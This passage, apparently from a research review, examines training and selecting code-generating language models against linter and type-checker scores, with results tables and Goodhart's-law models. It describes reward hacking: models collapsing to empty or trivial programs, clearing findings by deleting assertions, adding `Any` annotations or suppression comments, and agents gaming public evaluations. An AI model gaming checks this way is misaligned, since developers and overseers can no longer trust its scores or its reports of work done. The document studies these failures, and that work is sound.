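Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning from Verification Feedback*, report this kind of shift. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Penalties from Ruff alone could push the models towards shorter completions, which had fewer findings but were not reliably more correct. Combining Ruff with unit tests in the reward reduced this tendency and raised the share of problems solved at the first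 attempt by up to 13 percentage points. Skopin and Kotelnikov recommend tracking completion length as well as the pass rate, because a change in length can reveal such a shift.

Length can remain a problem even when the reward includes tests. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* combines penalties from the linter Ruff with unit tests. This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's MBPP score from 46.0% to 65.3%, but the researchers still list length bias in the rewards as future work. They didn't train a model without Ruff, so it is unclear how much Ruff contributed to the gain.

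Even with tests in the reward, REAL gives an empty program that fails all of them 0.5, as much as a correct program with one finding. Before training, 78% of the smallest model's programs failed the Mypy check, and none of those could earn more than 0.5. Yet this model did not collapse when tests were part of the reward. One likely reason is that an annotated program that satisfies Mypy earns more than 0.5 if it passes even one test. The model already satisfied Mypy about a fifth of the time, so training had plenty of higher-reward examples to reinforce.

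### Correctness after training on Mypy alone

Yao and colleagues later trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with each part of the reward separately. The table shows the results on 519 algorithmic problems not used in training.

| Parameters | Reward | Solves the problem | Passes Mypy | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
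| | Mypy | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | None (original model) | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| | Tests | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| | Mypy | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| | Both | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Mypy | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

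After training on Mypy alone, with no reward for passing tests, the smallest model solved only 23 problems, down from 102 before training, even though all but one of its 519 programs passed the Mypy check. The largest model solved 293, down from 306, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the programs in this comparison were empty. The smallest model may have written simple but wrong programs rather than empty ones.

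Training on tests alone caused the opposite problem in a set of 85 database tasks. The share of the largest model's programs that passed the security detector fell from 88% to 6%, while the share that solved the task rose from 65% to 87%. Tests with ordinary inputs don't reveal an injection vulnerability, and inserting a value directly into the query is a simple way to get the right answer. When trained with both rewards, the same model solved 86% of the tasks, and all its programs passed the detector.

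The combined reward sometimes reduced correctness. On 164 other security tasks, the smallest model solved 73% after training on tests alone and 59% after training on both rewards. The largest model's score fell by only about two points. On the algorithmic problems, adding Mypy to the tests didn't reduce the number of problems the largest model solved, and the smallest model solved more. These figures support including tests in the reward, especially when the model is weak, but they don't show that tests fully protect correctness.

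### Security scores from the training detector

All the quality figures for REAL come from the same kind of checker that supplied the reward. A model that had learned to pass the detector's checks without making its programs secure would score just as well. The detector uses rules of thumb to identify safeguards, so it would probably accept a placeholder in the wrong place, as in GPT-4o's faulty query for counting rows. Tests could catch that mistake, but neither tests nor the detector would catch a safeguard that works for ordinary inputs but fails against an attacker.

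The detector may also report faults in safe code, because it was designed to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, even if that means more false alarms. For comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned some models on known safe solutions, and the code these models wrote passed the detector on only about half of the 164 security tasks. The models may have learned the safe patterns badly, or the detector may have rejected safe code.

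Both sets of security tasks come with unit tests for safety, which Yao and colleagues used as an alternative training reward independent of the detector. On the 164 tasks, the largest model passed the detector 83% of the time after training on the detector, compared with 47% after training on the safety tests. This comparison favours the model trained on the detector, because the detector also did the scoring. That model also solved more tasks (76% against 63%), which is stronger evidence because the detector has no influence on that figure. Running the safety tests on both models' programs would have shown whether the security advantage was also real. The evaluation included no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether developers would find the annotated programs easier to read.

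### Pylint as the only reward

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, training on Pylint's score alone caused no such collapse. DiffuCoder solved far more HumanEval problems after this training than after training on tests. A problem counted as solved only if three separate solutions all passed. A model that solves a problem in 90% of its attempts has only a 73% chance of passing all three times. A reward can therefore raise the number of problems counted as solved partly by making a model's answers more consistent.

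Ouyang and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. One was given for any answer that contained code, and another for code that Python could parse. They repeated the comparison with a second diffusion model, Dream-Coder.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9% | 14.9% |
| | Pylint | 67.1% | 15.5% |
| | Any code | 65.2% | 14.0% |
| | Code that parses | 52.0% | 7.3% |
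| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| | Pylint | 70.9% | 4.0% |
| | Any code | 68.3% | 8.1% |
| | Code that parses | 67.5% | 7.7% |

For Dream-Coder, Pylint was only slightly better than tests on HumanEval, and on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench it did half as well as the reward for any code. The two rewards were nearly equal on MBPP, with Pylint 0.9 points ahead for DiffuCoder and 0.1 points behind for Dream-Coder.

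DiffuCoder did almost as well on HumanEval when it was rewarded for producing any code, whatever the code contained, as when it was rewarded for its Pylint score. The difference amounts to about three problems out of 164, so most of the Pylint reward's 13-point advantage over tests doesn't depend on Pylint's rules. The large gain therefore gives less reason to think that Pylint penalises faults that stop programs from working.

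Rewarding DiffuCoder for passing tests may have made it worse. The results table doesn't include the model before this training, but the other runs fit that explanation. When DiffuCoder trained without hints, it solved 48.0% to 54.1% of the HumanEval problems in all six runs that included tests in the reward, and 65% to 68% in three of the four runs that didn't. In nine further runs with the test reward alone, the model received parts of a reference solution as hints during training. It solved 63.8% to 68.9% in seven of these, so a reward from tests isn't harmful in itself. It seems to work badly mainly when the model seldom finds a working program.

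Ouyang and colleagues instead suggest that combined rewards gave weak results because components that are easy to raise, such as Pylint's score, dominate the training and leave the tests with little influence. This fits the training curves, in which the test component stayed low while the others rose. But if Pylint had simply dominated, the combination of Pylint, tests and the two simpler rewards should have performed much like Pylint alone, and it solved only 54.1%. Faulty tests are another possible explanation. The training data used machine-written tests, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge may be unreliable, although the same tests worked well in most of the runs with hints. Chance may also explain some of the differences, since each setting had only one training run.

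Pylint's advantage applies mainly when the training problems are so hard that the test reward gives little guidance. The 67.1% came from training on the hardest subset, where programs seldom passed any tests. After training on the easiest subset, the best single reward for HumanEval was similarity to a reference solution, at 63.2%.

The model couldn't game the reward with an empty answer, because a program received a Pylint score only if the answer contained code that parsed. A program with only a docstring and a line printing zero would still have earned full marks. DiffuCoder evidently didn't write many such programs, or it would have solved far fewer of the benchmark problems, though none of these benchmarks measures readability.

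### Rewards for parts that a test needs

Unit tests are themselves code, and an analyser can check whether they contain the parts that a useful test needs. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained an early version of OpenAI's Codex to write tests in C# for methods from 82 open-source projects. Their analyser checked for two required parts:

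- an assertion, which is a statement that checks a result
- a call to the method under test

It also checked for two test smells, which are signs of a poorly designed test:

- the same assertion twice in a row
- conditional logic or exception handling, which makes a test harder to follow

A test with a syntax error earned −1. Any other test earned one point for each rewarded property it satisfied. The researchers tried many combinations of properties, and the best one rewarded tests for calling the method under test and for avoiding conditional logic and exception handling.

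The model trained on this combination wrote valid syntax 99.6% of the time. The share of tests with an assertion rose by 23 percentage points to 96.5%, and about 91% of tests called the right method. Conditional logic and exception handling fell from 2.6% of tests to 0.03%. The model also did better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 on all these properties. Because these two smells were already rare, most of the improvement came from including required parts such as assertions.

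Assertions became more common even though this reward didn't include them. In the researchers' data, 34% of the calls to the method under test were inside an assertion, so rewarding the call probably encouraged assertions too. Rewarding more properties directly didn't necessarily help. When the reward included all four properties, only 89.8% of tests had an assertion and 84.7% called the right method.

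Steenhoek and colleagues didn't measure whether the tests compiled, passed or covered more of the code, and no developers rated the tests. A test that called the right method, ignored the result and asserted that true is true would satisfy all four properties while checking almost nothing.

The researchers also encountered collapse. When they began reinforcement learning from the original Codex model, it produced empty tests or repeated the same assertions and comments. An empty test contains neither smell, so it earns the full reward if the reward covers only one of them. Even the best combination pays an empty test one of its two points, but a proper test earns both. Steenhoek and colleagues used several safeguards:

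- They first fine-tuned Codex on tests that already contained the required parts and had neither smell.
- They deducted a penalty when the model's output drifted too far from that of the fine-tuned model.
- They tested saved versions of the model on separate projects and kept the one with the best total for all four properties, including any that the reward left out.

Choosing a version by a total that includes properties outside the reward can catch a model that improves one property at the expense of the others, but it doesn't protect properties missing from the total. Comments and descriptive test names, which the researchers consider desirable, became less common than in the original model's tests. The researchers suspect the initial fine-tuning, which had already made both rarer, more than the reward.

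### Possible reasons for the different outcomes

The experiments differ in too many ways for us to isolate a cause by comparing them. The clearest evidence is about the starting model, because Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with the same procedure. After training on Mypy alone, the smallest model lost more than three quarters of its correctness and the largest lost almost none. Steenhoek and colleagues also found training unstable with the original Codex, so they used the fine-tuned version to reduce the problem. A model that often writes useful, clean programs gives the reward more good examples to reinforce.

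Pylint's rules may also be better suited to training without tests than REAL's. Pylint weights errors such as undefined names more heavily than style findings, and fixing an undefined name can make a program work, while adding a missing annotation doesn't. This is conjecture, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't train separate models on Pylint's error and style rules. REAL's results also weigh against an explanation based only on whether rules target errors or style, since the same Mypy rules had very different effects on models of different sizes.

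How a score counts findings could matter as much as which rules it applies. A single finding reduces REAL's quality reward to zero, and each additional line could contain one, so a model has a reason to write shorter programs. Pylint's score divides findings by the number of statements, which weakens that reason and gives the model some reason to pad its code. Ouyang and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which left little room for padding. They didn't compare Pylint's score with a plain count of the same findings, so the effect of dividing by statements is unknown.

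REAL and the diffusion experiments also used a penalty for drifting from a reference model, like the one that Steenhoek and colleagues applied. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities for the same output differ. If the reference model stayed fixed and training continued until it reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the model would write a program y with a probability proportional to

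π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the program's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Yao and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.01. Even with the larger value, one additional point of reward would multiply a program's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The penalty would hardly restrain a model that had found a much better-paid trick.

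Real training stops long before this point, so the length of training may matter more than the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, and a longer run might have led DiffuCoder to write trivial programs. They also replaced the reference model with the current one every 64 steps, so their penalty limited how fast the model could drift but not how far it could drift in total. No experiment varied the length of training or the penalty while keeping everything else the same.

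The formula does suggest why a stronger model might be safer. If an empty program and a useful one both earn the full reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and the trained model writes them in the same proportion as the original did. Before training, 68% of the largest Qwen model's programs that passed Mypy also solved the problem, compared with 23% for the smallest. After training on Mypy alone, the shares fell to 57% and 4%. The largest model kept most of its advantage, as expected from the formula, but the formula alone can't explain why both shares fell. The original models may also have passed Mypy mostly on easy problems, which would make the 68% and 23% figures look too favourable.

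## Why some gains reach human judges and others do not

In most experiments that raised an analyser score, nobody asked people to judge the resulting code. The table compares the main language-model experiments, with "None" in the last column where there was no human comparison.

| Study | Target | Method | Compared with | Change in score | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and Aitchison | Weighted findings, plus tests | Training | The same training without the analysers | Up 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Experts preferred the code in 78.6% of pairs |
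| Kadam | Tests passed with no findings | Training, then best of four | Best of four without the training | 6.3 and 6.7 fewer findings per 1,000 lines | Up 0.07 on a five-point scale (±0.26) |
| Kadam | Pylint, Bandit and Safety findings | Analyser loop | Best of four | 7.5 to 10.5 fewer findings per 1,000 lines | Down 0.14 (±0.26) |
| Kadam | The same findings, plus tests | Best of four | A single draft | 6.1 to 8.2 fewer findings per 1,000 lines | None |
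| Wadhwa and colleagues | CodeQL findings | Several revisions, filtered by CodeQL | The original file | All findings cleared | Developers accepted 45% of revisions |
| Blyth and colleagues | Bandit and Pylint findings | Analyser loop | The first draft | Programs with convention findings down from 85.8% to 11.4% | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Mypy, plus tests | Training (7 billion parameters) | Training on tests alone | Programs passing Mypy up from 15.0% to 92.3% | None |
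| Ouyang and colleagues | Pylint's score | Training | Training on tests | The evaluation measured problems solved instead | None |
| Wynter | CodeAssure findings | Agent repair with a deletion check (Fable 5.1) | The agent alone | Runs with the defect gone up from 80% to 100% | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Semgrep findings | Gate after each revision | No gate | Sequences with more serious findings down from 11.5% to 0% | None |

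The size of the change in score is a poor predictor of how people judge the code. Kadam's analyser loop removed about half of the findings left by best-of-four selection, but raters marked its code slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error. The Bristol experts clearly preferred the quality-trained code, even though a little tidying could have raised its score as much.

The 45% acceptance rate in the CORE study measures how often reviewers judged a specific edit to an existing file safe to accept, whereas the other raters compared or graded whole programs.

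### The Bristol preference and Kadam's ratings

The 78.6% preference and the 0.07-point rise probably differ mainly because Kadam's baseline already used an analyser to choose among four programs. His automatic measurements show how much that choice helped. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the readability and maintainability of every program from 1 to 5, with a correction for length. Its grades correlated at 0.72 with the average of two human raters' grades.

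| Average grade from the model judge | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Best of four | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Trained on tests and findings, then best of four | 4.51 | 4.44 |

Selection accounts for 0.74 points of the 0.77-point total gain for the 31B model, and 0.31 points of the 0.48-point gain for the 26B model. A comparison with single drafts would therefore have made the trained models look much better. But selection also filtered programs by the example tests in the task, so its gains are not all due to the analyser.

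The type of judgement also matters. Judges can prefer one program to another because of a difference too small to move either program's rating from 3 to 4. If rating differences between paired programs follow a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation s, judges will choose the program given the better treatment in a share Φ(δ/s) of comparisons. If s is one point, Kadam's difference of 0.07 corresponds to 53%, and the top of his interval, 0.33, corresponds to 63%. Even 0.33 would correspond to 78.6% only if s were about 0.4 points. Asking for a choice instead of a rating can therefore explain the whole discrepancy only if paired programs usually differed very little.

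The role of model size is less certain. The small Bristol model probably had more clutter to remove than the Gemma models. Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, those that did better on recent programming contests tended to have fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). But best-of-four selection raised the judge's grade by 0.43 for Claude Opus 5.5 and by only 0.37 for the much weaker gpt-oss-120b. The Opus figure may be inflated because Opus was grading its own code. No experiment has applied one training method to models of very different sizes and asked people to judge the results.

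### Shared quality and rule-specific variation

An analyser score varies partly with the quality that developers care about and partly with features that only the rules reward. A simple model of this is

S = rQ + √(1 − r²) × E

where S is the score, Q is quality as developers would judge it, and E is the rule-specific part. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, E is unrelated to Q, and r is the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.6, which is high by the standards of the complexity metrics, S = 0.6Q + 0.8E.

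Suppose S and Q are jointly normal, and a model writes four programs for a task, from which the one with the highest score is selected. On average, that score is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The program's expected quality is then 0.6 × 1.03, or 0.62 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected rule-specific part is 0.8 × 1.03, or 0.82. The user gets a better program, but in standard deviations its quality rises less than its score.

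Editing can produce the same score with very different effects on quality:

| How the score rises by 1.03 | Change in quality | Change in the rule-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best of four | +0.62 | +0.82 |
| Editing only what developers care about | +1.72 | 0 |
| Editing only what the rules reward | 0 | +1.29 |
| Satisfying the rules at some cost to quality | −0.50 | +1.66 |

A static-analysis score partly reflects qualities that people also value and partly reflects compliance with the analyser's specific rules. Selecting among finished programs by score means taking both parts as they occur together in each program. Repeatedly revising a program in response to the analyser's output can change either part separately, and the edit that only satisfies a rule is often the smaller one.

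Kadam's human ratings fit this account. He himself tended to rate programs higher when they had fewer maintainability findings (a correlation of −0.81 across 440 programs). Yet the loop halved the findings without raising the ratings. The raters weren't told which technique had produced each program, but they may have recognised some techniques by their style. They also disagreed enough that a small gain or loss can't be ruled out.

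Training is probably more like selection at first. GRPO reinforces whole programs that the model already writes, and a weak model's cleaner programs may also be its more careful ones. Longer training can shift the balance towards programs that satisfy the rules in easy ways. This would explain why the Bristol model improved and why REAL's early models produced empty programs, but no experiment has measured both effects during training.

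### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, all of which can affect a fixed set of rules:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for the part of the score unrelated to quality. This is why a score gain of 1.03 brought a quality gain of only 0.62.
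- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds for ordinary programs breaks down for extreme ones. An empty program has no findings, but it is useless.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the score without changing whatever linked it to quality. Adding empty docstrings doesn't make the author more careful.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims exploits the measure. A vendor whose customers compare models by their SonarQube findings could train a model to reduce the count by any means.

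In the regressional case, quality still rises. Under the jointly normal model, it keeps rising as more programs are sampled, reaching 1.06 standard deviations with sixteen. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes somewhere, for example when an unusual kind of bad program earns a high score.

Suppose one program in twenty has an emptied function body that wins every ranking, and its quality is two standard deviations below the average of ordinary programs. The other programs follow the jointly normal model. The expected quality of the chosen program is then:

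| Programs per task | Without emptied programs | With emptied programs | With emptied programs, but tests reject them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.85 | −0.11 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.06 | −0.65 | 1.04 |

A little selection helps even with the flaw, but more selection gives a worse result than picking one program at random. Filtering out programs that fail tests restores nearly all of the gain because tests detect this flaw. Filtering would not help against padding, which doesn't change how the program behaves.

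Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict people's preferences. A large one stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training smaller ones. As the researchers optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

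gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

Those constants don't carry over to Pylint, which has no training data and no parameters to enlarge. A rule set's mistakes are easier to inspect and correct than a neural network's, since a developer can read the rule and write another to cover the gap. A rule set's score also has a ceiling, so it can't distinguish between programs that have no findings, while a learned reward can keep rising. A peak is still possible whenever high scores include a group of bad programs, as in the example.

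A bounded score also prevents a model from earning unlimited reward without becoming more useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen, even under a KL penalty, when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. A score between 0 and 10 has no such tail, although a useless program can still score 10.

The problem also grew with more optimisation in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a more recent study in which agents repeatedly revised GPU code and algorithms but saw only a public set of evaluations. The share of cases in which the public result improved without a gain on the hidden tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents were optimising performance, not analyser scores, so these rates don't predict how often a linter loop would fail. Kadam saw a smaller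 effect when he selected among samples by their analyser findings. On Gemma 4 31B, the share of programs that were both functional and secure fell when he drew more than four samples, but on Opus 5.5 it was highest with sixteen.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a limit on how badly optimisation can go if a proxy correlates with the true goal on the original model's behaviour. In the notation used here, the limit is

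ΔQ ≥ (ΔS − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r

where ΔQ and ΔS are the changes in average quality and score, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new distribution of programs has moved from the original one. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare programs more heavily than the KL divergence does.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If scores are normally distributed and r = 0.6, choosing the best of four programs guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.20 standard deviations, whatever form the relationship between score and quality takes. With eight programs, the correlation alone no longer rules out a loss, and with sixteen the loss could be as large as 0.65 standard deviations. Actual results may be much better, as the jointly normal case shows.

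This result applies to fixed rules as well as learned rewards. It requires a correlation measured on the model's own programs for comparable tasks, not on human-written code. It also guarantees little after extensive training. If a model learns to always write a program that it originally wrote once in a thousand attempts, χ² is 999, and the score would have to rise by more than 25 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

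Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when optimisation makes results worse on the true goal than they were before. Under that definition, an optimisation loop that removes static-analysis findings without changing code quality is wasteful but isn't reward hacking.

### Edits that clear findings

The same analyser can reward a repair, a pointless edit and a harmful one in a single short function:

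```python
def add_order(item, quantity, orders=[]):
    assert quantity > 0
    orders.append((item, quantity))
    return (orders)
```

The function adds an order to a list. Pylint reports the list used as a default value, the missing docstring and the unnecessary parentheses. Ruff's annotation rules produce four findings, one for each of the three parameters and one for the return value. Bandit reports the assertion because Python skips assertions in optimised mode.

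The default list causes a real bug. Python creates the list once, when it defines the function, so every call that doesn't pass in a list adds to the same one. One customer's order can then appear in another's list.

| Kind of edit | Change | Findings cleared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | Use `None` as the default and create a new list inside the function | 1 | Orders no longer leak between calls |
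| Harmless cosmetic change | Write `return orders` | 1 | Slightly tidier code |
| Empty gesture | Add the docstring "Add order." | 1 | Another line to read, but no new information |
| Empty gesture | Annotate every parameter and the result as `Any` | 4 | A type checker accepts any value |
| Harmful change | Delete the assertion | 1 | The function accepts an order for −5 items |
| Harmful change | Add a comment that disables the rule on default values | 1 | The bug remains, and Pylint no longer warns about it |

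A plain count of findings scores the `Any` annotations four times as high as the repair. It also scores deleting the assertion the same as replacing it with an explicit check that raises an error, which is what Bandit's warning should prompt. Weighting findings by severity helps with the first problem but not the second, because both edits to the assertion clear the same finding.

An edit's category can depend on the surrounding program. Deleting the assertion is less serious if every caller has already checked the quantity. Disabling a rule is reasonable if the finding is a false alarm. The edits that pleased the Bristol experts included removing unused imports and variables, which is somewhere between a cosmetic change and a real repair. The edit to Blyth's database query counts as harmful because it cleared the finding but broke the function.

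Human judges should therefore notice an improvement when the model cleared most findings by repairing the code or at least tidying it. If the model mainly makes token changes to satisfy the analyser, the score can rise just as much without changing the ratings. A few harmful edits can also cancel out many small improvements. None of the experiments reports how the cleared findings divide among these categories, although Wynter separates deletion from repair.

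### How often coding agents suppress warnings

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often coding agents add comments that switch off an analyser's rules. A baseline for human developers comes from *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects that use Pylint, or about one for every 900 lines. Many of them switched off naming rules.

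Developers mostly had defensible reasons for suppressing warnings, including false alarms, unsuitable settings and misleading messages. But in the ten projects that Hu and colleagues examined in detail, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning. For example, a programmer may correct a badly styled class name and forget to remove the comment that suppressed the warning. Old comments can also hide new faults. In 59 of 1,537 suppression histories, the researchers found that a comment had probably hidden later warnings by accident, at least 184 warnings in total.

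Some agent systems are designed to suppress warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a SonarQube warning is justified, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The agent is told to prefer a comment that silences a single line, because an annotation on a whole class could hide warnings in code added later. However, the comment silences every SonarQube rule on that line.

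*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When they can't remove a type error without changing the program's behaviour, they insert a suppression comment that marks a bug for human review or explains a harmless pattern. A program also compares the JavaScript before and after each edit and alerts the agent to any change in behaviour. A suppression can be the right choice here, because the alternative is an unrequested change to a working program. If the score left out suppressions, the agents would get the same credit for labelling a bug as for fixing it.

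The closest measurement of agents' habits concerns types in TypeScript, a language that adds type checking to JavaScript. Its type `any` turns off most of those checks for a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by people. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also made more use of assertions that make the compiler accept the programmer's stated type for a value.

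The ninefold difference may overstate the agents' preference for `any`, because the comparison is per pull request and agents may have changed more code. Agents also used legitimate type features more often. The pattern varied by tool, with Cursor adding `any` about 2.5 times as often as it removed it and GitHub Copilot removing it more often than it added it. The study also doesn't show that agents chose `any` to silence a checker, since it may be written because the correct type is hard to work out.

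Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%, while they accepted 25.3% of the human ones and rejected 2.6%. If all four rates cover the same pull requests, most of the human ones were still undecided. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 91% of the human pull requests and 52% of the agents'. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers tolerate these shortcuts.

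The harm from `any` is also uncertain. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) reports that avoiding it had some benefits but was not significantly linked to fewer bugs. Bogner and Merkel concluded that developers needn't avoid it at all costs. A reward that treats every `any` as a serious fault could therefore lead a model to write complicated type declarations that help nobody.

Agents may also hide errors in ways that can't be found by counting suppression comments. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports a 47% rise in code that catches errors without evaluating their cause. The figure comes from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. It describes a trend across codebases, so it can't be used to determine how much of that code agents wrote.

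### When optimising the score is worthwhile

Many rules describe faults that developers would want to repair, such as the shared default list, undefined names and files left open. A finding can also give a model information it wouldn't work out for itself. Wynter planted violations of project conventions, such as console output where the project forbids it. Working alone, Haiku repaired the violation in 11 of 40 runs, before any check that the code compiled. With the findings and the deletion check, it repaired the violation in 38.

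Project-specific rules have to exist before anyone can optimise for them. Nine free tools, including SonarQube, Semgrep, Pylint and Ruff, together detected only 8 of Wynter's 31 defects in their standard configurations. Because she chose many defects that broke project-specific rules, this result doesn't show how much the tools miss in general. But a model could reach a perfect score on a standard rule set and still break the conventions its reviewers care about most.

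The practical case for selection is strong. Kadam tried best-of-four selection on the two Gemma models, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 5.5. It reduced findings and raised the model judge's grades for all four, without rewriting any program to suit the rules. The share of back-end programs that were both correct and secure under real attacks rose by 7 to 8 percentage points for the three open models. It rose by 2 points for Opus 5.5, but that gain was statistically uncertain. The ranking also used tests, so the analyser wasn't solely responsible for the improvements. A team that already runs tests and a linter can still copy the whole procedure.

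On the same attack-based benchmark, the analyser loop raised the share of correct and secure programs by 3 to 6 points over a single draft on every model. This shows that clearing findings can improve code, although the loop didn't clearly beat best-of-four sampling. A team that would otherwise accept the first draft may therefore benefit from a loop, even if sampling would have worked equally well.

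Keeping only the revisions that pass a set of tests makes both methods safer, but how much safer depends on the tests. Kadam's loop kept a revision only if it passed the examples in the task description. On three of the four models, its programs still passed fewer of the hidden tests in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, than a single draft did, with a largest loss of 9.9 percentage points. On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, the loop made no detectable difference to correctness. The results may differ because the models had seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, or because they already scored close to 100% on that benchmark and so had more room to lose.

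## What evidence would validate the score as a target

No published experiment has tested an analyser score as a target across several models, several strengths of optimisation and more than one kind of human judgement. The Bristol test comes closest, but its experts saw only Qwen's code.

Arif and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property, discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other properties, such as size, and predictive validity if it predicts the outcomes it should. A score used as a target needs all three both before and after optimisation. To test this, researchers have to vary how strongly the analyser influences the code, keep everything else the same, and ask developers about the resulting code.

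### The human outcome

Developers can judge code in at least five ways, and the choice affects what a study can show.

| Outcome | What people do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Choose the better of two programs for the same task | Detects small differences | Doesn't show how large the difference is |
| Rubric rating | Grade a program on named qualities, such as naming and structure | Shows which quality changed | People use the scale differently |
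| Comprehension test | Work out what the code returns, or find a bug | Has right and wrong answers | Suits short pieces of code |
| Later change | Add a feature or repair a fault, against the clock | Closest to real maintenance | Slow, and developers differ greatly in speed |
| Merge decision | Accept a patch into a project or request changes | Applies a project's real standards | Mixes correctness, style and local custom |

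The time developers take to make a later change is the most convincing outcome, but also the most expensive to measure. Suppose the logarithms of their completion times have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a fairly slow developer takes almost three times as long as a fairly fast one. Detecting a 10% saving with a reasonable chance of success would then take about 350 developers in each group. The study would need fewer if each developer worked on code from both models, because this removes much of the difference in speed between people. A practical study could use pairwise preference for most comparisons and reserve timed changes for the two most important models.

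Merge decisions are hard to interpret without a human baseline. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Under the same conditions, they reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them (95% confidence interval about 54% to 80%). A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore have half the human rate, and METR reports its results adjusted in this way.

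The maintainers were more consistent when they could give partial credit. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. They also recorded whether they rejected a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was badly written. A study of analyser scores needs the same breakdown, since only rejections for badly written code bear directly on readability.

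### Agreement between raters

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code. For 30 examples of each kind of task, they checked whether a majority of other annotators made the same choice as the developer who requested the code. The majority agreed with the developer in 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits to existing code. These figures are rough because each comes from 30 examples, and the interval for edits (49% to 81%) just includes the 50% expected from guessing.

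Disagreement of this kind pulls a preference towards 50%. If one model's program is really better in a share p of pairs, and raters recognise the better program with probability q, they will prefer that model's program in a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of comparisons. When q is 0.7, even a model that is better in every pair wins only 70% of comparisons, and an observed preference of 60% means that it is better in 75% of pairs. Researchers therefore need to know q, or at least how often raters agree, before they can say whether a preference is weak because the programs are similar or because the raters are unreliable.

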